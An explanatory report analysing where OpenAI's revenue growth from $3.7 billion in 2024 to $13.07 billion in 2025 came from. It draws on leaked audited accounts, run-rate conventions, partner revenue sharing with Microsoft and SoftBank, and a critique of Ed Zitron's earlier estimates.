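# Where OpenAI's revenue growth from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 came from

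## What OpenAI sells and how its revenue is counted

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, its chatbot, released in November 2022. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and employers, and charges other companies to use its models in their own software. In June 2026 the newsletter writer Ed Zitron reported from leaked audited accounts that OpenAI's revenue had risen from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

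The published accounts do not break revenue down by product. Tracing the extra $9.37 billion requires combining OpenAI's announcements, payments by its partners, customer counts and estimates by outside firms. These figures rarely measure the same thing. Some are a full year's sales, while others are one month's sales scaled up to a year. Some cover all of ChatGPT, while others cover only the part that individuals pay for.

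### Products and prices

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that the company began with consumer subscriptions, then added workplace subscriptions, and built an API business alongside them. An API, or application programming interface, lets another company's software send requests to OpenAI's models and receive their answers.

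OpenAI's *Pricing* page in April 2024 listed a free version of ChatGPT and one paid plan for individuals, Plus, at $20 a month. On 5 December 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* announced a plan with nearly unrestricted use of the company's best models for $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus. Pro was on sale for less than four weeks of 2024, so almost all of its 2025 revenue counts as growth.

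OpenAI launched Go, its cheapest paid plan, in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, about a fifth of the ₹1,999 that Plus cost there, according to Business Today's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Go in India for Rs399 a month* (2025). It then expanded Go to 170 more countries but didn't offer it in the United States until January 2026, at $8 a month, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). The $8 price therefore can't be used to estimate what Go subscribers paid in 2025. Many people could subscribe to Go without adding much revenue.

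Employers buy ChatGPT by the seat, meaning one employee's place on a workplace plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Team* (January 2024) lists a price for smaller organisations of $25 per user a month billed annually, or $30 billed monthly. Larger organisations buy ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023 without giving a price (Snider, 2024, *OpenAI's Latest ChatGPT Enterprise Offering Targets Collaboration*). Without that price, outsiders can't calculate exact revenue from the number of seats.

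OpenAI renamed Team to ChatGPT Business in August 2025 without changing the price. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Business* now lists standard seats at $20 or $25, but those are later prices, and applying them to 2025 would understate what customers paid.

API customers pay for the text that the models process. OpenAI measures this text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and charges separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and those the model produces (output). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the company's new flagship model at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the smallest version, GPT-5 nano, at $0.05 and $0.40.

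Suppose a software company sends 100 million tokens in a month and receives 20 million back. It would pay $325 with GPT-5 but $13 with GPT-5 nano, so token counts alone are a poor guide to revenue. Prices also changed during 2025. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-5 cost half as much as its predecessor GPT-4o for input and the same for output. The same traffic would have cost $450 with GPT-4o. But Willison added that GPT-5's hidden reasoning counts as output, and that most requests would use more output as a result. If output in this example rose to 32.5 million tokens, the GPT-5 bill would also be $450.

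OpenAI also earns money from partners. Microsoft, its largest early backer, sells OpenAI's models to customers of its Azure cloud and uses them in its Bing search engine. Microsoft pays OpenAI roughly 20% of the revenue from both, according to KnowTechie. The Information reported that in mid-2024 OpenAI's share of the Azure sales was only about 5% of its annualised revenue, or some $170 million of $3.4 billion. The Japanese investment group SoftBank is also a paying customer.

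Advertising contributed no revenue in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI started showing ads to some American users of the free version and Go on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Friar had already described a free tier supported by ads and commerce as part of the business.

### Recognised revenue and run rate

The $13.07 billion is recognised revenue, which means OpenAI counts sales in the period when it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. American accounting rules require this, as Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition* guide explains.

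The difference matters most for annual plans. If a firm buys ten Team seats on 1 October 2025 and pays for a year in advance at $25 per seat a month, OpenAI receives $3,000 in October. It has delivered only three months of service by the end of December, so it recognises $750 in 2025 and the remaining $2,250 in 2026. An outside company that tracks customers' payments would see the full $3,000 in October.

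A run rate is how much a company would sell in a year if every month were like the latest one. OpenAI and the press also call it annualised revenue, or ARR, for annual recurring revenue. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI multiplies its current monthly revenue by twelve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue*. According to The Decoder's later *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by thirteen. The choice makes little difference. Multiplying a 31-day month by twelve gives 372 days of sales, about 2% more than the 364 days in thirteen four-week periods.

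Growth makes a far larger difference. If a company sold $500 million of services in January and increased its monthly sales by $106 million each month, it would sell $1,666 million in December, which gives a run rate of about $20 billion. Its sales for the whole year would total about $13 billion, because it sold much less in the early months.

This is how OpenAI could take in $13 billion in 2025 and, by Friar's account, end the year with an ARR of more than $20 billion. Friar called the larger number both revenue and ARR in the same sentence. There is a similar gap for 2024, when ARR was $6 billion and the accounts showed revenue of $3.7 billion.

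A year's revenue also depends on how sales grow between January and December, so the run rates at the start and end of the year are not enough to work it out. With the same January and December sales but constant growth of 11.6% a month, the invented company's total for the year would have been $11.8 billion instead of $13 billion, because more of its growth would have come late.

A run rate also depends on which revenue a company includes. OpenAI's June 2025 figure covered consumer products, workplace ChatGPT plans and the API, but excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reaches $10B in annual recurring revenue as ChatGPT adoption accelerates* (2025). Accounts include such income once the company has earned it, so dividing OpenAI's announced run rates by twelve and adding up the months should give a little less than the audited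 total, even if every figure is right. Analysts consider the run rate a sometimes misleading measure, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* (KSL, October 2026).

### Sales made through partners

When a customer buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft, OpenAI must decide how much of the sale to count as its own revenue. Suppose the customer pays Microsoft $100 and Microsoft passes $20 to OpenAI. With gross reporting, OpenAI would record $100 of revenue and an $80 expense for Microsoft's cut. With net reporting, it records $20 of revenue, which is the amount it keeps under either method.

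The American rule, whose text PwC reproduces, determines which number a company must report. A company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and reports gross revenue. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is the "agent" and reports its fee. Signs of control include being mainly responsible for delivering the service and being able to set its price. In the rule's example, a website takes a 10% commission on goods that other firms price and ship. On a $100 order, the website's revenue is $10.

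Applying the rule takes judgement. Two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider in Azure sales and counts only its own 20% share, while its rival Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales in full.

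By contrast, OpenAI reports revenue from its direct sales in full, before subtracting the 20% of revenue it owes Microsoft under their partnership. A $100 subscription on OpenAI's own website therefore adds $100 to revenue, though $20 of it goes to Microsoft. If a business stopped buying through Azure and spent the same $100 on OpenAI's own API, OpenAI's reported revenue from that customer would rise from $20 to $100. Some growth in API revenue could come from such switches.

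The method used to count partner sales can change reported revenue by billions of dollars. In September 2026 the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion, but it was $50 billion by the company's usual method. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the higher figure to an attempt to count partner sales as Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The size of the difference depends on the partner's share. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and such sales made up half of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters analysis carried by KSL. Net reporting would therefore have lowered its total by about 8%. OpenAI keeps only a fifth of Azure sales, so gross reporting would multiply the recorded amount by five.

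### Two ways of dividing the total

OpenAI and the press divide its revenue either by customer, into consumers and businesses, or by product, into ChatGPT and the API. The results differ because workplace ChatGPT plans count as business revenue, along with the API, in the first division and as ChatGPT revenue, along with personal subscriptions, in the second.

| Source of revenue | Consumer or business? | ChatGPT or API? |
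|---|---|---|
| Plus, Pro and Go | Consumer | ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) and Enterprise | Business | ChatGPT |
| API | Business | API |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Often left out | Often left out |

In a hypothetical example, OpenAI earns $45 from personal ChatGPT plans, $20 from workplace ChatGPT plans and $35 from its API. Consumers then provide 45% of revenue and businesses 55%, while ChatGPT provides 65% and the API 35%. A reader who mistook the ChatGPT share for the consumer share would overstate consumer revenue by about 44%.

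This mistake appears in published reports. In the summer of 2026, Friar told shareholders that OpenAI now earned more from its enterprise business than from its consumer business. The Next Web covered this under the headline *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, which does not follow from what Friar said. The invented company's business revenue also exceeds its consumer revenue, but $20 of that business revenue comes from ChatGPT, which is still the larger product by a wide margin.

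News outlets can break down revenue from the same announcement differently. SiliconANGLE divided the June 2025 run rate into consumer products, workplace ChatGPT products and the API, while The Decoder described the same total as ChatGPT subscriptions and API sales.

Subtracting the consumer share from the ChatGPT share for the same period gives the share from workplace plans. In the invented company, that is 65% minus 45%, or 20%. The subtraction works only if both percentages are of the same total. It doesn't work if one is a share of recognised revenue for the full year and the other is a share of December's run rate, or if only one of the totals includes Microsoft's payments.

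## What the leaked accounts show about revenue

### The leak and its confirmation

Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited statements for 2024 and 2025 on 15 June 2026, US time. He is a prominent critic of the AI industry, but this article is short and has little of his usual commentary. It lists revenue, four types of cost and the resulting losses for each year, then some of OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft and SoftBank.

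Zitron shared the numbers with the Financial Times before publishing them. People familiar with the matter confirmed them to the newspaper, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Edwards wrote in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked* (2026) that Zitron and the newspaper had both obtained copies of the statements. But the newspaper mentions only Zitron's figures and the people who confirmed them, so it is safer to treat Zitron's report and the newspaper's as a single leak.

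The newspaper also rounded its figures, giving 2025 revenue as about $13 billion, and didn't print the cost of providing the service. The more exact numbers come from Zitron alone, although he wrote that the Financial Times had verified the documents.

Earlier reporting supports the accounts' 2024 total of $3.7 billion. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, wrote that OpenAI had told shareholders its revenue was about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, roughly 16% more than in all of 2024. Dividing $4.3 billion by 1.16 gives about $3.7 billion.

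*Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, points out that the leaked figures also undercut Zitron's earlier work. Zitron had argued that other journalists greatly overstated OpenAI's sales, and that the company made only $2.27 billion in the first half of 2025. For both that number and the audited total to be right, OpenAI would have had to make $10.8 billion in the second half, nearly five times as much as in the first. Zitron is unlikely to have invented figures that contradict his own claims.

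Zitron's lists are also consistent with each other. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion, and its net loss grew from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion, mostly because of a non-cash accounting charge. Subtracting the 2024 operating loss from that year's total costs of $12.48 billion leaves revenue of $3.70 billion, so the published $3.7 billion is off by no more than about $10 million. For 2025, the four types of cost add up to $33.98 billion. Subtracting revenue of $13.07 billion leaves an operating loss of $20.91 billion, which differs from the published $20.92 billion only by rounding.

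Some caution is still reasonable. In *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) was inclined to reserve judgement on documents she hadn't seen herself. She expected OpenAI to publish final versions within months.

### What the audit covers

In an audit, an outside accounting firm tests samples of a company's transactions against evidence such as contracts and bank records. It then gives an opinion on whether the company's financial statements as a whole are free of errors big enough to mislead a reader. Deloitte's Irish firm audited the 2024 accounts of OpenAI Ireland (2025), a subsidiary, and concluded that they "give a true and fair view" of the subsidiary's finances at the end of the year and its profit for the year.

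Zitron neither named the auditor of the accounts for the whole of OpenAI nor quoted its opinion, so readers can't tell whether the auditor expressed any reservations. They also have only the figures he copied out, which *OpenAI, adding it up* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, describes as "portions" of the financial statements.

Even so, the audited totals are the best evidence of how much revenue OpenAI had in each year, and any estimate of revenue by product has to add up to them. An audit of annual statements doesn't cover the run rates that executives announce or the product figures that a company gives investors separately, and it doesn't show whether customers will keep paying.

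### How much revenue grew

OpenAI's revenue grew 253%, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, an increase of $9.37 billion.

Because 2024 revenue was so much smaller, a product's share of the growth depends far more on its share of 2025 revenue than on its share of 2024 revenue. A product that brought in half of OpenAI's revenue in both years would have grown from $1.85 billion to about $6.54 billion, contributing half of the increase. If its 2024 share was 40% instead, it would have contributed 54% of the increase. If instead its 2025 share was 60%, it would have contributed 64%. Good evidence about 2025 can therefore make up for quite poor evidence about 2024.

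### Was OpenAI selling below cost?

A company can grow revenue quickly by charging less than its service costs to provide. If OpenAI sold $20 monthly subscriptions that each cost $30 to serve, investors would be paying for a third of the service, and the growth might vanish once OpenAI raised prices to cover its costs.

The accounts allow a partial test. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, which for OpenAI is probably mostly the computing power to run its models. Revenue minus this cost is gross profit, and gross profit as a percentage of revenue is gross margin.

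| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | +$9.37 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | +$4.85 billion |
| Gross profit | $1.05 billion | $5.57 billion | +$4.52 billion |
| Gross margin | 28.4% | 42.6% | +14.2 points |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | +$4.62 billion |
| Sales and marketing as a share of revenue | 30.0% | 43.8% | +13.8 points |

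For each extra dollar of revenue in 2025, cost of revenue rose by about 52 cents. The other 48 cents went towards OpenAI's remaining costs.

The journalist Garrison Lovely emphasized these margins in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Zitron had long argued that AI companies lose money even on paying customers, and had said in a podcast that running the models cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue, excluding training. On 2025 revenue, that would be $26 billion to $39 billion, but the audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. Lovely concluded that OpenAI earns far more from ChatGPT than it spends running it, even with hundreds of millions of people using it for free.

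The figures don't establish this for ChatGPT alone, because they combine it with the API, and a healthy margin on one could hide a loss on the other. They are also averages across all customers, so some heavy users may well have cost more than they paid. But the accounts do contradict the idea that OpenAI's overall sales growth came from charging less than the cost of service.

One of Lovely's readers objected that he had left out sales and marketing costs, which a company also has to recover from its customers. These costs slightly exceeded gross profit in both years, by about $60 million in 2024 and $160 million in 2025, so OpenAI had no gross profit left for developing new models.

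Research and development, which includes training models, cost $19.18 billion in 2025, more than all of OpenAI's revenue. Lovely replied to critics that he had never called OpenAI profitable. He argued that a company that makes money on its average customer can grow until it covers even very high fixed costs, while one that loses money on each customer runs out of cash sooner by growing.

The disagreement is over whether training is a fixed cost. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* points out that the research behind one model probably helps with the next, which may earn far more. This supports treating training as an investment. But Edwards argued that AI companies can keep their customers only by producing the best models. If he is right, OpenAI has to keep paying for training to keep its existing revenue, and subscribers' payments in 2025 covered only part of the cost of what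 made them subscribe.

Total costs grew more slowly than revenue. OpenAI spent $3.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. Edwards's figures for this spending, $2.37 and $1.60, are actually the operating losses per dollar of revenue.

### Other measures of the margin

*Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, based on figures the company gave investors, whereas the audited figures imply a rise from 28% to 43%. OpenAI continued to use the investor measure in 2026. Documents for shareholders put the margin at 39% in the first quarter, up from 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026).

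The Decoder calls the 33% an "adjusted" gross margin, which suggests that OpenAI calculated it differently from the margin in its accounts. A 33% margin on $13.07 billion of revenue implies costs of about $8.8 billion, $1.3 billion more than the audited cost of revenue. The difference could be computing for free users, if OpenAI's accounts record some of it outside cost of revenue. But that wouldn't explain 2024, when a 40% margin implies costs of $2.2 billion, $0.4 billion less than the audited figure. The adjusted calculation must therefore differ from the accounts in at least two ways, which the published figures don't identify.

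OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after covering the cost of servers for paying users, rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* (2025). The article attributes the improvement to cheaper rented computing power, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier.

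This measure comes closest to Lovely's question about paying customers, and it supports his answer. His central claim holds on all three measures, which are above zero in both years. His further claim that the gross margin is improving depends on which measure is used, because the margin OpenAI gave investors fell in 2025.

### Did marketing bring in the growth?

OpenAI's spending on sales and marketing grew more than fivefold, from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion, while its revenue grew 3.5-fold. It spent an additional 49 cents on sales and marketing for each additional dollar of revenue.

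The figures can't establish that spending on advertising and a larger sales team caused much of OpenAI's growth. That spending may have brought in customers, but OpenAI may also have hired salespeople because companies were already asking for its products. To separate these explanations, one would need to know how many customers each kind of spending brought in and how many would have come anyway, which two annual totals don't show.

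Timing also complicates the comparison. OpenAI spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, according to figures Willison quoted on Hacker News. That leaves $3.7 billion for the second half, or about two thirds of the year's total. A customer who subscribed because of an advertisement in November would have paid for only a month or two by the end of December. If the late spending worked, much of the resulting revenue would appear in 2026.

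Sales and marketing may also include the cost of free usage. Willison wondered what the $2 billion had paid for, since he didn't remember seeing many advertisements for ChatGPT. Another forum user replied that companies usually count free usage as sales and marketing because it attracts customers. An anonymous reply is weak evidence about OpenAI's books, but if OpenAI does this, some of the increase reflects more people using ChatGPT for free.

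OpenAI may record part of the cost of running its models outside cost of revenue. The research firm Sacra puts that cost at $8.4 billion for 2025, while the audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $0.9 billion elsewhere in its accounts, possibly under sales and marketing.

Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only 9% of its sales and marketing spending, Cape Fear Advisors calculated from Zitron's figures. This suggests that servers rented from Microsoft for free users accounted for at most $527 million, or 9%, of sales and marketing spending. The total spent on servers for free users could be higher because OpenAI also rents servers from other companies.

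OpenAI therefore spent heavily on sales and marketing while its revenue grew, but the accounts don't show how much went on advertisements, salespeople or free access to ChatGPT, or which product the spending helped to sell.

### What the published figures leave out

Zitron's article contains one revenue total for each year. It doesn't divide that total:

- between ChatGPT and the API
- between consumers and businesses
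- between countries or regions
- between quarters or months

The Financial Times added that OpenAI was making $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, but it didn't publish a monthly series.

The article also omits the number of paying customers and OpenAI's total deferred revenue, the money customers have paid for service they haven't yet received. Deferred revenue would help outsiders compare what customers paid with the revenue in the accounts. If it rose by $1 billion during the year, for example, customers paid OpenAI about $1 billion more than it recognised as revenue.

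The full statements might contain some of this information in a revenue breakdown that Zitron hasn't published, but OpenAI may never have included one. American accounting rules require listed companies to break down revenue in the notes to their accounts, but allow private companies to disclose much less.

Zitron wrote in June that the documents were detailed and that he planned to report on them in more depth within a month. He doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of revenue since. His original article, last updated on 26 August, doesn't include one, and none of the headlines on his newsletter's front page from 22 July to 1 September is about a follow-up on the accounts. One of those articles examines OpenAI's importance to Microsoft, but Zitron based it on Microsoft's disclosures and analyses by Bloomberg.

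Zitron returned to OpenAI's revenue in October, after the confusion over whether its run rate was $70 billion or $50 billion. In *Annualized Enron Rate*, he criticised the use of run rates and discussed how OpenAI counts sales through partners (Zitron, 2026). On how OpenAI counts these sales, he quoted the Financial Times instead of the leaked documents.

A share offering could also reveal the missing figures, because a company has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a description of its business before selling shares to the public. OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially to the American securities regulator in June 2026, which lets the regulator review it before the public can read it. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, the company announced the filing only because it expected the news to leak, and said it hadn't decided when to go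 public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI could therefore keep the draft private for the rest of the year, and it appears not to have released a public version.

Zitron's article links revenue to only two particular customers, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million), both of which are OpenAI investors.

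## Payments between OpenAI, Microsoft and SoftBank

### How much the two investors contributed

SoftBank's $867 million and Microsoft's $303 million add up to $1.17 billion, about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The other 91% came from customers not named in the published figures.

Zitron writes in his article that the two companies "paid" OpenAI these sums, but in his post about it he calls them revenue. Payments and revenue can differ. OpenAI's revenue from SoftBank would have been lower than $867 million if some of the money was for service in 2026, and higher if SoftBank still owed OpenAI money at the end of December.

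SoftBank invested $7.5 billion in OpenAI in April 2025 and another $22.5 billion in December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, so the $867 million can't be everything it paid OpenAI that year. The figure is probably OpenAI's revenue from sales to SoftBank. Companies often list such revenue separately in their accounts when the customer is a large investor.

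If so, SoftBank accounts for at most 9.3% of the $9.37 billion increase in revenue, which assumes it paid nothing in 2024. If it paid $100 million that year, for example, its share of the increase would be $767 million, or 8.2%. SoftBank didn't announce its large deal with OpenAI until February 2025, so its 2024 spending was probably small.

Microsoft's payments contributed at most 3.2% of the increase in OpenAI's revenue, and almost certainly less, because Microsoft was already paying OpenAI in 2024. In mid-2024, OpenAI's share of Azure sales was about $170 million a year. If Microsoft paid roughly that much for the full year, its payments grew by about $130 million in 2025, or 1.4% of the increase.

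### What SoftBank bought

In February 2025, SoftBank Group (2025) announced that it would spend $3 billion a year to deploy OpenAI's products across its companies, which include the telecoms operator SoftBank Corp. and the chip designer Arm. Employees throughout the group would get ChatGPT Enterprise. The companies would also use "Cristal intelligence", a set of AI tools that OpenAI would customise for each company and connect to its internal systems. SoftBank Corp. planned to use it to automate more than 100 million workflows.

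The $867 million is only 29% of the announced $3 billion a year. Spending at that rate from the day of the announcement would have come to about $2.7 billion by the end of December. SoftBank may have started slowly. The $3 billion may also include payments to other suppliers, since SoftBank promised to spend it on deploying OpenAI's products rather than to pay it all to OpenAI.

The two companies also agreed to set up an equally owned joint venture to sell Cristal intelligence to large Japanese companies. The venture did not launch until 5 November 2025 and planned to offer the product in 2026, according to SoftBank Group (2025), which spells the name "Crystal". SoftBank Corp. would be the first user. Sales to other Japanese companies therefore account for little or none of the $867 million.

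Ordinary workplace seats can't explain most of the $867 million either. At the monthly Team price of $30 a seat, it would pay for 2.4 million seats for a year, many times the number of people SoftBank employs. OpenAI doesn't publish its Enterprise price, but SoftBank must have bought a lot besides standard seats, such as customised systems or use of the API. All of this counts as business revenue, though the announcements don't show how to divide it between ChatGPT and the API.

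SoftBank's own accounts don't establish the amount. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, which includes only the last nine months of 2025. Its note on related parties (people and companies with close ties to the group) lists items such as licence revenue from Arm's Chinese affiliate and dividends to SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, but no purchases from OpenAI.

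That doesn't contradict Zitron's figure. SoftBank owned only about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Accounting rules generally presume that an investor has significant influence if it owns at least 20%, so SoftBank may not have had to treat OpenAI as a related party. The payments could easily be included in a larger total, such as the group's $25.1 billion of selling, general and administrative expenses.

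### When an investor is also a customer

An investor that buys from a company it partly owns may buy more than it needs, because higher sales can raise the value of its stake. By November 2026, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, according to Singh in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* It had also borrowed $10 billion on terms that could require it to put up more cash or repay early if OpenAI's shares lost much of their value. Singh's main concern is that trouble at OpenAI would spread through SoftBank, but the investment and the loan also give SoftBank a reason to want OpenAI's revenue to look strong.

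Because SoftBank owns 11% of OpenAI, each dollar it spends on purchases from OpenAI must raise OpenAI's value by about $9 for SoftBank to recover that dollar on paper. In September 2026, SoftBank valued its holding at $99.6 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth at least about $770 billion, or about 15 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. If other investors had valued the revenue from SoftBank's purchases at the same multiple, SoftBank's stake would have gained more on paper than the purchases cost.

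But investors can value a sale less highly if they know the buyer is a shareholder, and a paper gain doesn't give SoftBank its cash back. There is also some evidence that SoftBank used what it bought. In November 2025, SoftBank Group said it had created about 2.5 million custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. This shows that employees tried the product on a large scale, but not how often they used these GPTs afterwards or whether the purchases were worth $867 million to SoftBank.

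In the most worrying kind of circular deal, a company gives its customer the money to buy its products. SoftBank's investments and purchases in 2025 both moved money to OpenAI, so OpenAI wasn't funding SoftBank's purchases. Later years will be harder to judge, because OpenAI has agreed to lease data centres that SoftBank backs, and those payments will go the other way.

Without SoftBank's purchases, OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have been $12.2 billion, still 230% more than its revenue from all customers in 2024.

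Microsoft's purchases from OpenAI raise less concern. Zitron reported that OpenAI had $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025, 57 times what Microsoft paid OpenAI. If investment and trade between the two companies inflated sales, they mainly inflated Microsoft's.

### The revenue share in both directions

Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and the API, and pays OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to a Verge article quoted in Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. According to The Decoder, OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider of the Azure service, so it counts only its 20% share of those sales as revenue.

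If the $303 million Microsoft paid OpenAI was all a 20% share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's models, that revenue was about $1.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI's revenue excludes the remaining $1.2 billion or so. The accounts therefore correctly show what OpenAI earned but understate what businesses spent on its models that year.

### Zitron's estimate from Azure records

Late in 2025, months before he obtained the audited accounts, Zitron used the revenue share to estimate OpenAI's sales. He had seen documents listing OpenAI's quarterly payments to Microsoft since the start of 2024. If OpenAI pays Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, its revenue should be five times those payments. OpenAI's payments of $454.7 million for the first half of 2025 implied revenue of about $2.27 billion.

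| Period | Paid to Microsoft | Revenue implied by a 20% share | Audited or reported revenue | Payments as a share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.70 billion | 13.3% |
| January to June 2025 | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion | 10.6% |
| July to September 2025 | $411.1 million | $2.06 billion | Not published | Unknown |

Zitron was fairly careful at first. He wrote that revenue was "at least" the implied amounts, listed some income the documents might have left out, and said he couldn't reconcile his results with earlier reports. But he wrote that he could see no way for OpenAI to reach $13 billion in 2025.

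By April 2026 he was more confident. In a passage that Pixel Envy quotes, he called 2025 revenue of $13 billion very unlikely because OpenAI would have needed to make $8 billion in a single quarter. This follows from his numbers, since the payments implied revenue of $4.33 billion by the end of September. OpenAI would have needed another $8.7 billion in the last three months of the year, more than four times the implied revenue for the previous quarter. He also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were misleading their investors.

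The audited total of $13.07 billion shows that Zitron's estimate of OpenAI's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was too low. OpenAI was making about $2 billion a month by the end of the year, so it probably made no more than about $6 billion in the last quarter. That leaves at least $7 billion for the first nine months, over 60% more than Zitron estimated.

The same method also falls short for 2024, by $1.23 billion. Zitron noticed this gap at the time, but the $3.7 billion figure came from press reports, many based on forecasts, and he gave more weight to the payment records. The audited accounts have since confirmed the press reports.

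Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, accused Zitron of building "a whole fictional narrative" on numbers he had misread. Heer thinks Zitron has a pattern of writing to fit a story about AI companies rather than the evidence, but he also argued that other outlets should have credited Zitron for the leaked accounts. Zitron's article on those accounts doesn't mention his earlier estimate or explain why it differs from them.

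Heer is right that the conclusion was wrong and that the accusation of misleading investors went too far, but he doesn't show that Zitron misread the documents. The assumption that the payments were exactly 20% of all OpenAI's revenue was wrong, but the payment figures themselves may be accurate.

### Why the method may have failed

One possible reason is that some sales fall outside the revenue share. OpenAI might owe Microsoft nothing on SoftBank's purchases, for example, or on Microsoft's own payments. But those two customers paid $1.17 billion in all of 2025, and the gap was about $2 billion in the first half alone, so other sales would have to be exempt as well.

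Microsoft may also have subtracted what it owed OpenAI before recording OpenAI's payments. If OpenAI owed $100 and Microsoft owed $20, Microsoft would have recorded $80, and dividing by 0.20 would give $400 of revenue instead of $500. Even if all of the $303 million Microsoft paid OpenAI for 2025 had come in the first half, adding it back would raise the estimate from $2.27 billion to only $3.8 billion, below the reported $4.3 billion.

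Together, these two explanations fit 2024 quite well. If Microsoft paid OpenAI $170 million that year, and both exempted that amount from the revenue share and subtracted it from what OpenAI owed, OpenAI's recorded payments would have been about $536 million, not far from the actual $494 million. The explanations fit the first half of 2025 less well. If half of the year's revenue from Microsoft and SoftBank came in those six months, OpenAI's payments would have been about $592 million, but the documents show $455 million.

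A delay in the records could explain more of the gap. If the records were two quarters behind, the payments listed from July 2024 to June 2025 would be for sales made in 2024. Those payments total $761.7 million, which implies revenue of $3.81 billion, close to the audited $3.7 billion. A one-quarter delay would close only about half of the gap.

This match suggests a delay but isn't strong evidence of one. When a company's sales are growing steadily, late payments look much like payments at a lower rate, because they are based on older, smaller sales. Zitron also updated his article to say that the records used accrual accounting, so each amount belongs to the quarter in which it appears. If that is correct, a delay can't be the explanation.

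The payments jumped by 66% between the second and third quarters of 2025, after growing by between 20% and 23% in each of the previous three quarters. A sudden rise in sales, a late payment or a change in which sales the share covered could have caused the jump. None of these explanations has been proven, and more than one could be true.

### The dispute over $70 billion or $50 billion

The treatment of partner sales was also the main reason OpenAI's annualised revenue for September 2026 was first reported as almost $70 billion and then as almost $50 billion.

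*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, to almost $70 billion. Nine days later, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of almost $50 billion for September, after indicating nearly $70 billion at a separate event. OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters' questions, according to the report carried by KSL.

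The reported growth of 70% could still be right. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, an annual rate of $26.8 billion. Growth of 70% from a slightly higher starting figure of $29 billion would give about $50 billion. To reach $70 billion with the same growth, OpenAI would have needed to start at $41 billion, which is plausible only if the starting figure also included partners' sales in full.

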